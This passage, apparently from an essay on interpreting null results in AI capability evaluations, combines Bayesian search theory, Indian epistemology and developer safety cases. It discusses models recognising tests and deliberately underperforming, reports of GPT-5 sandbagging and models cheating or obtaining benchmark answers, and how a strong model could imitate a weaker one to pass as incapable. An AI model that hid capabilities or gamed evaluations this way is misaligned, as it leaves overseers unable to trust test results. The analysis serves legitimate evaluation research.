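Search teams faced the same problem after Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. The aircraft carried two flight recorders, each with a beacon that should have sent sound signals under water. Teams on two ships listened along the intended flight path for 31 days and heard nothing. Two later sonar searches, in August 2009 and in April and May 2010, also failed.

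French investigators then asked a team of statisticians to work out where the wreck was most likely to be. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team used Bayes' rule to lower the probability of each place according to how likely the earlier searches were to have found the wreck there. They estimated that a ship's equipment had a 90% chance of detecting a working beacon within range, and that a beacon had an 80% chance of surviving a crash. The chance of detecting at least one of the two beacons was 92% if they survived or failed independently, and 72% if they survived or failed together. The team favored the second assumption and settled on 77%. Since no beacon was heard, they multiplied the weight of every place within range by 0.23.

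They were more sceptical about the search by aircraft and ships, which had looked for floating debris for almost six days before finding any. They gave this search a 70% chance of having been ineffective for unknown reasons. However thorough it appeared on paper, it could therefore reduce the weight of a place by at most 30%. This is the same calculation as in the example of the 300 trials, with "ineffective search" in place of "inadequate elicitation".

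Stone and colleagues doubted the beacons, so they drew a second map assuming that both had failed. Searchers found the wreck in April 2011, after one week, in an area that had high probability on the second map and that the listening ships had covered thoroughly. Investigators later connected one recovered beacon to a charged battery, and it made no signal. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, observes that nobody would have found the wreck if the searchers had ruled out areas already searched.

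Stone (2014) replies in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* that the team should have calculated the probabilities of beacon failure and of the wreck's location together, so that each failed search changed both. In the 300-trial example, with *a* at 0.8, this calculation raises the probability that the elicitation was inadequate from 20% to 26%. If the model has the capability, that probability is 99%. Evaluators who still suspect a capability after a long run of failures should therefore consider inadequate elicitation before bad luck as the explanation.

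The searchers who found the wreck used sonar, which detects objects on the sea floor whether or not a beacon is working. Evaluators can change their method too. Suppose the team in the example had divided its 300 trials equally between two methods, each with an independent 80% chance of being adequate. If neither method produced a success, the posterior would be 2.4% instead of 8%. Two real methods will usually share some weaknesses, as the two beacons did. If they use the same scaffold or the same grader, the posterior will be between 2.4% and 8%, and closer to 8% the more the methods have in common.

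## Models that may hold back during tests

A model may behave differently because someone is testing it, and this weakness may affect all the methods that evaluators use. Looking for a pot has no effect on the pot, but a model's behavior can depend on signs that it is in a test. Models can deliberately underperform, and Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes did.

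Fitness requires that if the model had the capability, the test would have revealed it. This conditional is false if a model with the capability would have withheld it, even when evaluators supply a good prompt, the right tools, enough computation and a competent grader. The thief who would have put out the lamp raised a similar difficulty, but the householder would notice that the lamp had gone out. When a model holds back, evaluators may see only failures that look ordinary. Checking its effort on other tasks can't rule this out, since it may do its best on those and not on this one.

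The chance that a model is holding back limits how far a null result can lower the probability that it has the capability, just as the chance of inadequate elicitation does. With a prior of 30% and a detection power of 99%, a null result would normally lower that probability to 0.4%. If there is a 10% chance that a model with the capability would hold back, the probability falls only to about 4.5%, and further trials of the same kind cannot bring it below 4.1%.

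A capability that stays hidden in a test can be compared to Dharmakīrti's invisible spirit, though the comparison is new. In both cases, the search looks the same whether or not the thing is there. But no lamp would let people see the spirit, whereas the capability may appear in real use, in a different test or after further training. It can do harm only if it appears in some conditions, so evaluators have a reason to look for those conditions.

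### Recognising a test

To hold back only during tests, a model must be able to tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, assembled 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were from evaluations. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real session, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google).

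A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so without prompting. To check whether it does, evaluators search its written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, or look for signs in its internal activity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives figures from Apollo's tests and from the company's replays of 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had set. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives figures for internal activity, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines that card.

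| Model | Where evaluators looked | Share showing recognition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Written reasoning, over the course of training | 20%, rising to 80% | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | Written reasoning in Apollo's tests | 27.7% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests at the same effort setting | 41.1% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests at maximum effort | 50.6% | OpenAI |
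| GPT-5.6 Sol | Written reasoning in replayed coding tasks | 2.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same replayed tasks | 9.6% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Internal activity in behavioural audits | 32% | cheema |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal activity in behavioural audits | 43% | cheema |

These methods measure different things, so their figures are hard to compare. Where evaluators used the same method on two models, the newer one showed more recognition that it was being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported a similar trend in Chinese models, which had gone from almost no recognition to nearly the American level within a few months.

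The figures from written reasoning probably understate how often models recognize tests, because a model can recognize a test without writing that it has. Li and colleagues cite a finding that models which do not reason in writing mention being tested less than 1% of the time, although they don't obviously behave as if unaware. Realistic material seems to help, since Astra showed far less recognition in the replayed tasks than in Apollo's tests. But evaluators can't easily disguise a test of pathogen design as ordinary office work.

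A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to a null result only if it changes what the model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was right or wrong.

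*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a stronger effect in a small experiment. When a line added to the task said that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative. The result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line revealed what the benchmark measured.

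Other evidence is weaker or harder to interpret. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that recognising tests had so far changed Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour only modestly. In cheema's view, the later card for Mythos 5.2 gives almost no information about the size or direction of the effect.

Most of these studies concern conduct, such as whether a model cheats, rather than ability. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, partly because the model so often recognised the tests. A low score on a test of ability should be read with similar caution, although recognising a test can also raise a model's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-research test and obtained its answers. Such cases are a reason to doubt a high score, but not a null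 result. None of these figures measures how often current models conceal a dangerous skill.

### What behaviour can show without cooperation

OpenAI accepts that it is difficult to tell deliberate underperformance from inability by looking only at a model's actions. Mahran makes this difficulty precise for one part of ability, which is telling inputs apart. Mahran assumes that every agent, whether a model or an evaluator, sorts inputs into groups whose members look the same to it, and that its reply depends only on the group.

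Mahran's worked example uses 20 solutions to problems as inputs, each with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. The evaluator reads only the final answer. A model that also reads the reasoning can ignore it and reply exactly like a model that reads only the answer, so the evaluator cannot tell them apart. Another model misreads every 8 as a 3, so it has to give the same reply to a solution ending in 8 and a matching one ending in 3. An evaluator who tries both will see it fail on one of them.

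A model that passes a test draws at least the distinctions needed to pass it. If a model fails, the evaluator can conclude that it misses a distinction only by assuming that it cooperates, which for Mahran means that it passes whenever the distinctions it draws would allow it to. Without this assumption, the evaluator cannot tell a model that misses a distinction from one that only answers as if it did, because both can give identical replies. A developer who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability is therefore assuming cooperation, even without saying so.

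Asking the model whether it draws a distinction does not remove the assumption, because a model that does draw it can deny this and behave in every test as though the denial were true. A test can expose the opposite error, in which the model claims to draw a distinction that it misses.

Evaluators also can't treat failure as a sign of concealment. Mahran describes a model that hides its ability to make finer distinctions than the evaluator by imitating an agent exactly as discerning as the evaluator. This model passes every test, while every honestly weaker model fails at least one, so a detector that flagged failures would flag only the honest models. Methods for detecting concealment should therefore also be tested on models that are simply weak.

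Evaluators can still detect concealment from behaviour if they know what honest failure looks like. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes how neuropsychologists use this approach to detect people who fake an impairment. On 100 questions with two options each, someone who knows nothing will get about 50 right. Guessing would produce a score of 30 or less only about once in 25,000 tests, so a person with that score has almost certainly recognised correct answers and avoided them. But a score of 50 does not prove ignorance, because someone who knows the answers could get 50 deliberately.

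Mahran's result is narrower than "tests cannot show inability" because it concerns only discrimination, the ability to tell inputs apart. In language models, discrimination and competence differ widely. Mahran treats copying as a way of telling inputs apart, so a model that can repeat any prompt word for word counts as distinguishing all prompts from one another. By that measure, the model always discriminates at least as finely as its evaluator, and all its wrong answers are failures of competence. The theorem therefore has no direct bearing on whether such a model can design a pathogen.

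A simpler point does carry over to dangerous capabilities, and it needs no theory of perception. If a strong model behaves exactly as a weak one would, no behavioural test can distinguish them. How much this matters in practice depends on whether real models can keep up the imitation. To do so, a model would need information about how the weaker one behaves, including where it makes mistakes.

The theory idealises models in other ways too. It assumes that the input alone determines the reply, with no memory of earlier questions, and that a model either always draws a given distinction or never does. Real models draw some distinctions unreliably, and their imitations may have flaws that a careful evaluator can find. Evaluators who find no flaws still need some reason to think that the model was making a full effort.

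### Evidence from inside the model

Evidence that does not depend on the model's choice of answer could help show whether it is holding back. Researchers can train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise signs of deception. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that probes vary from model to model and generalise poorly from one kind of deception to another. A probe that works on examples researchers constructed may therefore miss a kind of deception they did not think of.

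Mahran adds that probes have the same asymmetry as tests. If a probe responds differently to two inputs, the model represents them differently. But if it responds to both in the same way, that does not show that the model represents them in the same way, because the probe may be too crude to pick up the difference.

Intervening on a model's internal activity is more promising than only reading it. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered the activity associated with recognising a test, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. Evaluators could weaken that activity during a capability test and see whether the score rises. If it does not, it is more likely that the model was already trying its best, provided that the intervention stopped it from recognising the test. Outside evaluators usually cannot try this on commercial models because they have no access to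 the internals.

### Training and noise

Evaluators can also train the model to make a full effort, by rewarding success or giving it good examples to imitate. Mahran's bound doesn't cover this approach, because it concerns a model that stays the same throughout the evaluation. Mahran discusses two studies of abilities that researchers deliberately hid. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked an ability behind a password, further training on a few good demonstrations often recovered it. Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompting was enough for multiple-choice questions, but that in one case only further training restored a model's ability to write code.

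These successes are encouraging, but they involved planted skills, and natural ones may be harder to bring out. Training a model to show a real dangerous capability requires either demonstrations of the task or occasional successes by the model that can be rewarded. If training produces no improvement, the evaluators have a stronger null result than before, but they still have to ask whether the training would have worked on a model that had the capability.

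Another method is to damage the model slightly by adding random noise to its weights. Tice and colleagues did this in a study that Mahran analyses. Models that were doing their best got worse as the noise increased, but models instructed to underperform got better in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. The noise probably disrupts the underperformance before it disrupts the underlying skill. There is less evidence about models that underperform without being told or trained to, because the study includes only one such case.

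The method also works less well for difficult tasks. If a skill depends on many steps of processing, noise may destroy it before disrupting the concealment, and the score will not rise. Tice and colleagues caution that harder benchmarks may show a weaker pattern. Many of the capabilities that developers fear most are difficult ones, so the absence of a rise is weaker evidence that a model lacks them.

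### Models too weak to hold back

A developer might avoid these problems by arguing that the model cannot hold back. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* proposes tests of these two skills, which are at issue in the company's safety case for Gemini. It argues that a model that fails the tests very likely cannot successfully scheme, meaning covertly pursue its own aims, once in use. If the model also lacked the skill to recognise a test or hide an ability, evaluators could treat its failures on other tests as genuine.

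But this is another claim of inability, and the evidence for it is another failed search. A model will fail a test of stealth if it has none, but it might also fail if it has enough to hide its ability. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) describes the same circularity in tests of whether a model can manipulate people. Such tests rely on the model doing its best, yet deceiving evaluators about its abilities "is itself a form of manipulation". A low score is therefore weaker evidence of inability when the model is better at manipulation.

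Measurements of test recognition similarly assume that the model answers honestly. Li and colleagues reason that a model that cannot identify tests when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. They acknowledge the assumption, which neither they nor earlier researchers have checked. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 had found no deliberate underperformance. This is also a null result, and its strength as evidence depends on how likely the monitoring was to catch a real case.

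The argument from weakness therefore leads to a regress:

1. The model lacks the dangerous capability, because it failed the tests for it.
2. Those failures count because the model was not holding back.
3. It was not holding back because it is unable to, as its failures on tests of stealth show.
4. Those failures count because it was not holding back on the stealth tests either.

The fourth step needs the same support as the second, and more tests of the same kind will not supply it.

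Kumārila faced a similar regress, although the comparison is new. Each non-perception seemed to need another to make it known. His followers replied that non-perception works without anyone being aware of it. That doesn't help evaluators, who already know that the model failed but need to know that it was trying. Trying is part of fitness, and Pārthasārathi held that a searcher must be aware of fitness.

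Dharmakīrti's solution is more useful because he stopped the regress with a positive perception, that of the bare floor. Evaluators would need positive grounds for thinking that a model made a full effort or is too weak to conceal anything. They have such grounds for very small models. Nobody seriously suspects that a model which cannot write a coherent paragraph is hiding knowledge of virology, because of what people know about its size and training rather than because of a test of its ability to conceal things.

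The same grounds do not apply to the strongest current models. Deliberately doing badly on a test takes much less skill than carrying out a long harmful plan unnoticed, so a model could be able to do the first but not the second. The evidence that models recognise tests, together with Apollo's finding about GPT-5, suggests that some of them already have the abilities needed to hold back.

Developers can make a better argument if they test a long series of models. If skill at concealment grows gradually, some early model should conceal its abilities clumsily enough for evaluators to catch it. If they catch none, that would be evidence that the latest model is not expertly concealing anything. The argument fails if the skill can arrive in one large step, and the tentative difference between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 suggests that sensitivity to tests can change sharply from one release to the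 next. Among OpenAI's models, Apollo has already caught GPT-5 underperforming. If evaluators catch none of its successors, the newer models may be less inclined to hold back, or they may be better at hiding it.

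## How developers argue that a capability is absent, and who bears the burden of proof

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone has resolved these doubts about testing. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, although it had not established that Opus 4 needed them. The company was mainly concerned that the model could help people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic says its policy requires the higher level of protection if a model reaches a capability threshold, or if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below one.

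Under this rule, if the company doesn't know whether the model has the capability, it must use the same safeguards as if the model did. It may use the weaker safeguards only if it has enough evidence that the capability is absent, so the burden of proof falls on whoever claims that the model lacks it.

Anthropic planned to keep testing Opus 4 and said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it concluded that the model had not surpassed the threshold. Taken literally, this condition is easier to meet than the original rule, which required a model to be sufficiently far below the threshold, because a model just below the threshold would meet it. Evaluators need the margin because better elicitation can raise a model's score after the decision.

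Anthropic called the step proactive and said its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. But under the rule it had just stated, the safeguards were compulsory while the question stayed open. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that the company also had reason to prepare them early because it expected its next models to be increasingly likely to reach the threshold.

Anthropic did accept other null results. It ruled out the need for stronger safeguards on Opus 4, and it had earlier determined that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need the safeguards it adopted for Opus 4. These decisions are consistent, because a search may easily rule out a large ability even when it cannot rule out a small one.

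TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported that Opus 4 "hasn't technically passed" the threshold but that Anthropic could not rule out that it had. The first claim goes beyond what Anthropic had established, because the company did not yet know whether the model had passed.

### "Likely unable" in 2026

By 2026 the strongest models were passing so many tests that evaluators had trouble getting a null result. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and METR concluded that it could not establish an upper bound without more hard tasks. METR still believed that the model was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects lasting several weeks.

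The 38 tasks alone could not support this conclusion. METR also relied on the trend in earlier models, a little information from Anthropic, and mistakes it saw the model make. Mythos 5 occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. Observing a model's weakness can be better evidence of inability than not seeing it succeed. But a company that runs many copies of a model and checks their work might be able to tolerate occasional mistakes.

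The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a summary by METR that depends heavily on Anthropic's own evidence, which put METR largely in the position of Udayana's hearer. METR (2026) lists this evidence as scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic staff member. METR added background from its earlier work and ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

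### A safety case for inability

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is unusually explicit about its reasoning, as its external reviewers acknowledge in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. DeepMind published the proxy tasks it used to conclude that the model lacks the stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm by scheming.

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's case. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or meant it only as research. Their verdict is therefore harsher than it would be for a research paper.

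For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. A likelihood ratio expresses this comparison as a number, but they gave no numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. Their verdict on situational awareness followed the same pattern.

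One of the reviewers' counter-cases explains the gap. The tests of situational awareness covered a narrow set of behaviours. The stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested, so one shared fault could have caused several failures. DeepMind had not proved that the model was making a full effort, or made clear what tools and accumulated context it would have in use. None of the reviewers put it this way, but a Bhāṭṭa could say that they accepted the non-perception and denied that DeepMind had shown it to be fit.

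The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires stealth. Two software failures caused severe harm without anyone having to hide anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of mistaken orders in 45 minutes and caused losses of more than $460 million.

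These examples are less decisive than the reviewers suggest. Both were accidents, and Knight's loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage is the better example because it cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. It shows that a single accepted change can do damage on that scale under ordinary oversight. If a misaligned model could make such a change, even proof that it lacked stealth would not establish DeepMind's conclusion.

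Developers can also apply a null result to models that nobody has tested. According to the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind sets its alert thresholds so that, if one model stays below them, the company can assume that models developed before the next round of tests have not reached the dangerous level either. The reviewers point out that developers are meanwhile trying to improve some of the relevant skills, since situational awareness also makes a product more useful. They want the safety case to specify what behaviour would invalidate it.

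DeepMind listed several defeaters of its own case, the safety-engineering term for reasons that would undermine a claim if they were true. The company maintained that its case would still hold for the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

### Accepting the conclusion but not the method

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims to argue that the risk from misalignment is low. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Most of the others are about whether the models have harmful tendencies and whether safeguards would limit the damage. The limitations Anthropic lists include that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that they might recognise tests more often than it believes.

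Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact text, but it redacted nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

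The last point implies that the search was not fit. Jurkovic and colleagues could still accept the conclusion for a separate reason, the models' limited abilities at the time. But this is an inability claim, and developers are working to make it false.

That support may already be weakening. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a different section with much more access, including extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, found that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure too. Developers who argue that a model lacks a capability will therefore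 need better tests at a time when good tests are harder to make.

### What the frameworks require

Some developers' safety frameworks make fitness part of what the company has to show. The version of Anthropic's policy in force when it released Opus 4 required evaluators to test models without the safety training that could hide a capability, and to show that researchers with enough resources to represent realistic attackers could not get sufficiently useful results. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 similarly called for testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best scaffolds available. Both frameworks call for evidence of the bounded claim about what particular attackers could achieve.

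The developer still decides when it has done enough. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may test better or worse than its score suggests. Most of the frameworks qualify significant actions with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" that the companies do not define in measurable terms.

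These documents have some legal force. A developer can show that it complies with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires such a framework. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is unclear. If a company promised only "appropriate" elicitation, a regulator would struggle to prove that the company had broken its promise.

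Customers have even less evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes a hypothetical robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for machines that work beside people. The company could build its own safety argument more easily if the developer supplied a safety case for the model, but developers do not currently supply them.

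### Kumārila's default of trust

Regulators, customers and developers all have to decide what to believe while doubts remain. Kumārila had a general answer to this problem, although he did not develop it for absences, and applying it to evaluators is a new step. He wanted to show that people may rely on the Veda, and his critics demanded proof that the Veda was reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his reply, which runs as follows:

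1. Suppose people may rely on a cognition only after another cognition has shown it to be reliable.
2. The second is also a cognition, so they need a third to show that it is reliable, and so on.
3. The series never ends, so they may not rely on anything.
4. If they may rely on a later cognition without proof, they might as well have relied on the first.

Kumārila concluded that cognitions get their validity from themselves (*svataḥ prāmāṇya*), a doctrine usually called intrinsic validity. On the usual reading of Pārthasārathi, people are warranted in believing a cognition until something defeats it, though it may still be false. Uṃveka restricted intrinsic validity to cognitions that are in fact true, because mistakes are cognitions too. His version would not help evaluators, who would have to find out whether their conclusion was true before they could apply the doctrine.

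Keating, in *Kumārila Bhaṭṭa and Pārthasārathi Miśra on First- and Higher-Order Knowing*, distinguishes two kinds of defeater. The first directly contradicts the original cognition, as when someone who takes a shiny shell for silver looks again and sees that it is not silver. The second shows that the cognition had a faulty cause, as when someone who sees a shell as yellow learns that they have an eye disease. The second kind works more slowly, because the person has to realise that the disease explains the colour.

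Kumārila thought people should not doubt a cognition without a defeater. In a lost work that other writers quote, he warned that a person who always suspects a defeater that has not arisen "will go to destruction". Sucarita added that unlimited doubt would put an end to all worldly discourse.

An evaluator who followed Kumārila would treat "the model lacks this capability" as warranted until someone produced a success or found a fault in the test. But Kumārila applied this default only to definite cognitions, which excludes doubt. Anthropic was in doubt about Opus 4 and had not concluded that the model lacked the capability, so the default did not apply.

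Keating also argues that, for Pārthasārathi's Kumārila, people can know something without being in a position to know that they know it. To establish that they know it, they need an independent check. A team whose test was fit may therefore know that a model lacks a capability and still need a further argument when a regulator asks how it knows. Kumārila accepted this in practice. When the Buddhists challenged the Veda, he went beyond repeating that it was intrinsically valid and argued that errors in testimony come from flawed speakers, and that the Veda has no author who could be flawed.

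### Reliability that has to be shown

Buddhists in Dharmakīrti's tradition disagreed with Kumārila. As Pārthasārathi presents their view, people sometimes cognize a jar when there is no jar, so the cognition alone cannot settle whether one is there. They have to find that the thing works as a jar, for example by carrying water in it. Nyāya philosophers also held that people establish a cognition's validity from outside the cognition, typically by acting on it and succeeding. A thirsty traveller who sees water in the distance confirms that it is there by reaching it and drinking.

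Kumārila answered that the experience of carrying water is only another cognition, and that if it needs no proof, neither did the first cognition. This is a good reply to anyone who demands proof of everything, but a second check can still be useful. Carrying water in a jar rules out that it is a painting of a jar, which one look from across the room may not do.

To confirm an absence in this way, people would have to rely on it and come to no harm. Someone who believes there is no pot on the floor can walk across the floor in the dark, and a developer who believes a model lacks a dangerous capability can release the model and wait. But in the developer's case, the Buddhist gets the confirmation, and Kumārila's follower gets the defeater, only after the public has taken the risk. Evaluators can partly avoid this by confirming that their test works rather than that the capability is absent,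 for example with a positive control.

### Which default suits a null result

If developers had to prove that a capability was absent before anyone believed a null result, no model would ever pass, because evaluators cannot try every form of elicitation. Such a rule would not separate dangerous models from harmless ones. It would also discourage careful testing, since no result could clear a model. Unnecessary safeguards would hinder people who mean no harm, and Anthropic concedes that its own safeguards may occasionally affect legitimate questions.

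Trusting null results by default gives developers an incentive to test poorly, because the easiest way to get a null result is to search badly. The developers who tested least would have the most reassuring results. In Kumārila's example, the person who mistakes a shell for silver also suffers the consequences. A developer profits from a release, but most of the people an error would harm did not choose the test and cannot inspect it.

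Trusting by default also works only if defeaters tend to turn up. Kumārila thought that they usually do so without any special search. He is right about a shell mistaken for silver, since anyone who tries to sell it will soon find out. But attackers may keep a dangerous capability secret, so "no defeater has appeared" is itself the report of a failed search, and it counts for little unless a defeater would have appeared if the capability existed. Kumārila's defence of the Veda has the same weakness. Nobody can observe whether a sacrifice led someone to heaven, and he counted the resulting lack of defeaters in the Veda's favour. A critic can more reasonably reply that this lack is no evidence at all, since no defeater could have been observed.

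Demanding proof that a capability is absent is more reasonable than it first appears, because the proof need only cover what an attacker with stated resources could do. Anthropic judged that it had met a standard of this kind for Sonnet 3.7. A developer that fails to meet it may still be able to release the model with safeguards. Anthropic released Opus 4 with more than 100 security controls and filters against a narrow class of weapons-related requests, and left most other uses alone. If the model was harmless, these precautions wasted some engineering work and wrongly blocked some questions, whereas wrongly declaring the capability absent could have helped someone build a weapon.

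This argument is harder to accept when no safeguard is available. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot make users keep its filters, so a verdict of "not yet determined" would mean not publishing them. Researchers would lose a model they could study, and the rule would favour companies rich enough to pay for the most thorough tests. Asking for less evidence is reasonable where less harm is possible, but no one can determine from test results how much less to ask for.

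The burden of proof can also shift during the argument. A developer might first have to show what it searched and why the search would have found the capability, if it existed, within the stated budget. After that, critics who still doubted the result would have to give a specific reason, such as a tool that the evaluators left out. Similarly, Kumārila offered reasons once the Buddhists had given him an argument to answer.

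Critics can meet their share of the burden of proof only if they have access to the evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers who saw only the public version could not have found this reason for doubt. A developer that keeps relevant evidence from outsiders cannot fairly treat their silence as acceptance.

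### Whether known limits of elicitation are already a defeater

A developer might reply that nobody has found a fault in its own test. Evaluators have often failed to bring out everything other models can do, but the developer could compare this to knowing that some people have eye diseases. A person who knows this can still trust what they see, unless they learn that they have such a disease themselves.

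The strength of this reply depends on how common the fault is. If half a village had the disease, anyone there who saw a yellow shell should ask a visitor to look at it. Elicitation faults are common enough to matter, and some are very large, as the Naptime project showed.

Kumārila's own account of doubt supports the critic here. As Keating explains it, doubt arises when people have information that fits two possibilities and nothing that tells them apart. A score of zero fits both an incapable model and a badly elicited one, and evaluators have come across both. If a developer offers no evidence about its elicitation, doubt about its null result therefore has a basis. Sorted by Kumārila's distinctions, the grounds that a critic might offer differ considerably in force:

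| What the critic can point to | Effect on a bounded claim of inability |
|---|---|
| Someone with the stated resources has got the model to do the task reliably | Contradicts the claim |
| The score was still rising when the runs reached their token limit | Reveals a faulty cause |
| The model refused the task | Reveals a faulty cause |
| Tests of the same kind have often missed capabilities | Justifies doubt until the developer shows that this test was better |
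| Someone may one day invent a method that nobody can yet describe | None, if the claim has a date |

The possibility that the model held back is harder to classify. For GPT-5, which Apollo caught underperforming in some tests, there is specific evidence of a faulty cause. For a model that only recognises tests more often than its predecessors did, the grounds for doubt are closer to those in the fourth row. The concern has some basis, but probably no developer can yet prove that a strong model was making a full effort. Critics who reject every null result for lack of such proof are again making a demand that nobody can meet. A developer can at least state that its conclusion assumes the model cooperated, and give its reasons for thinking so.
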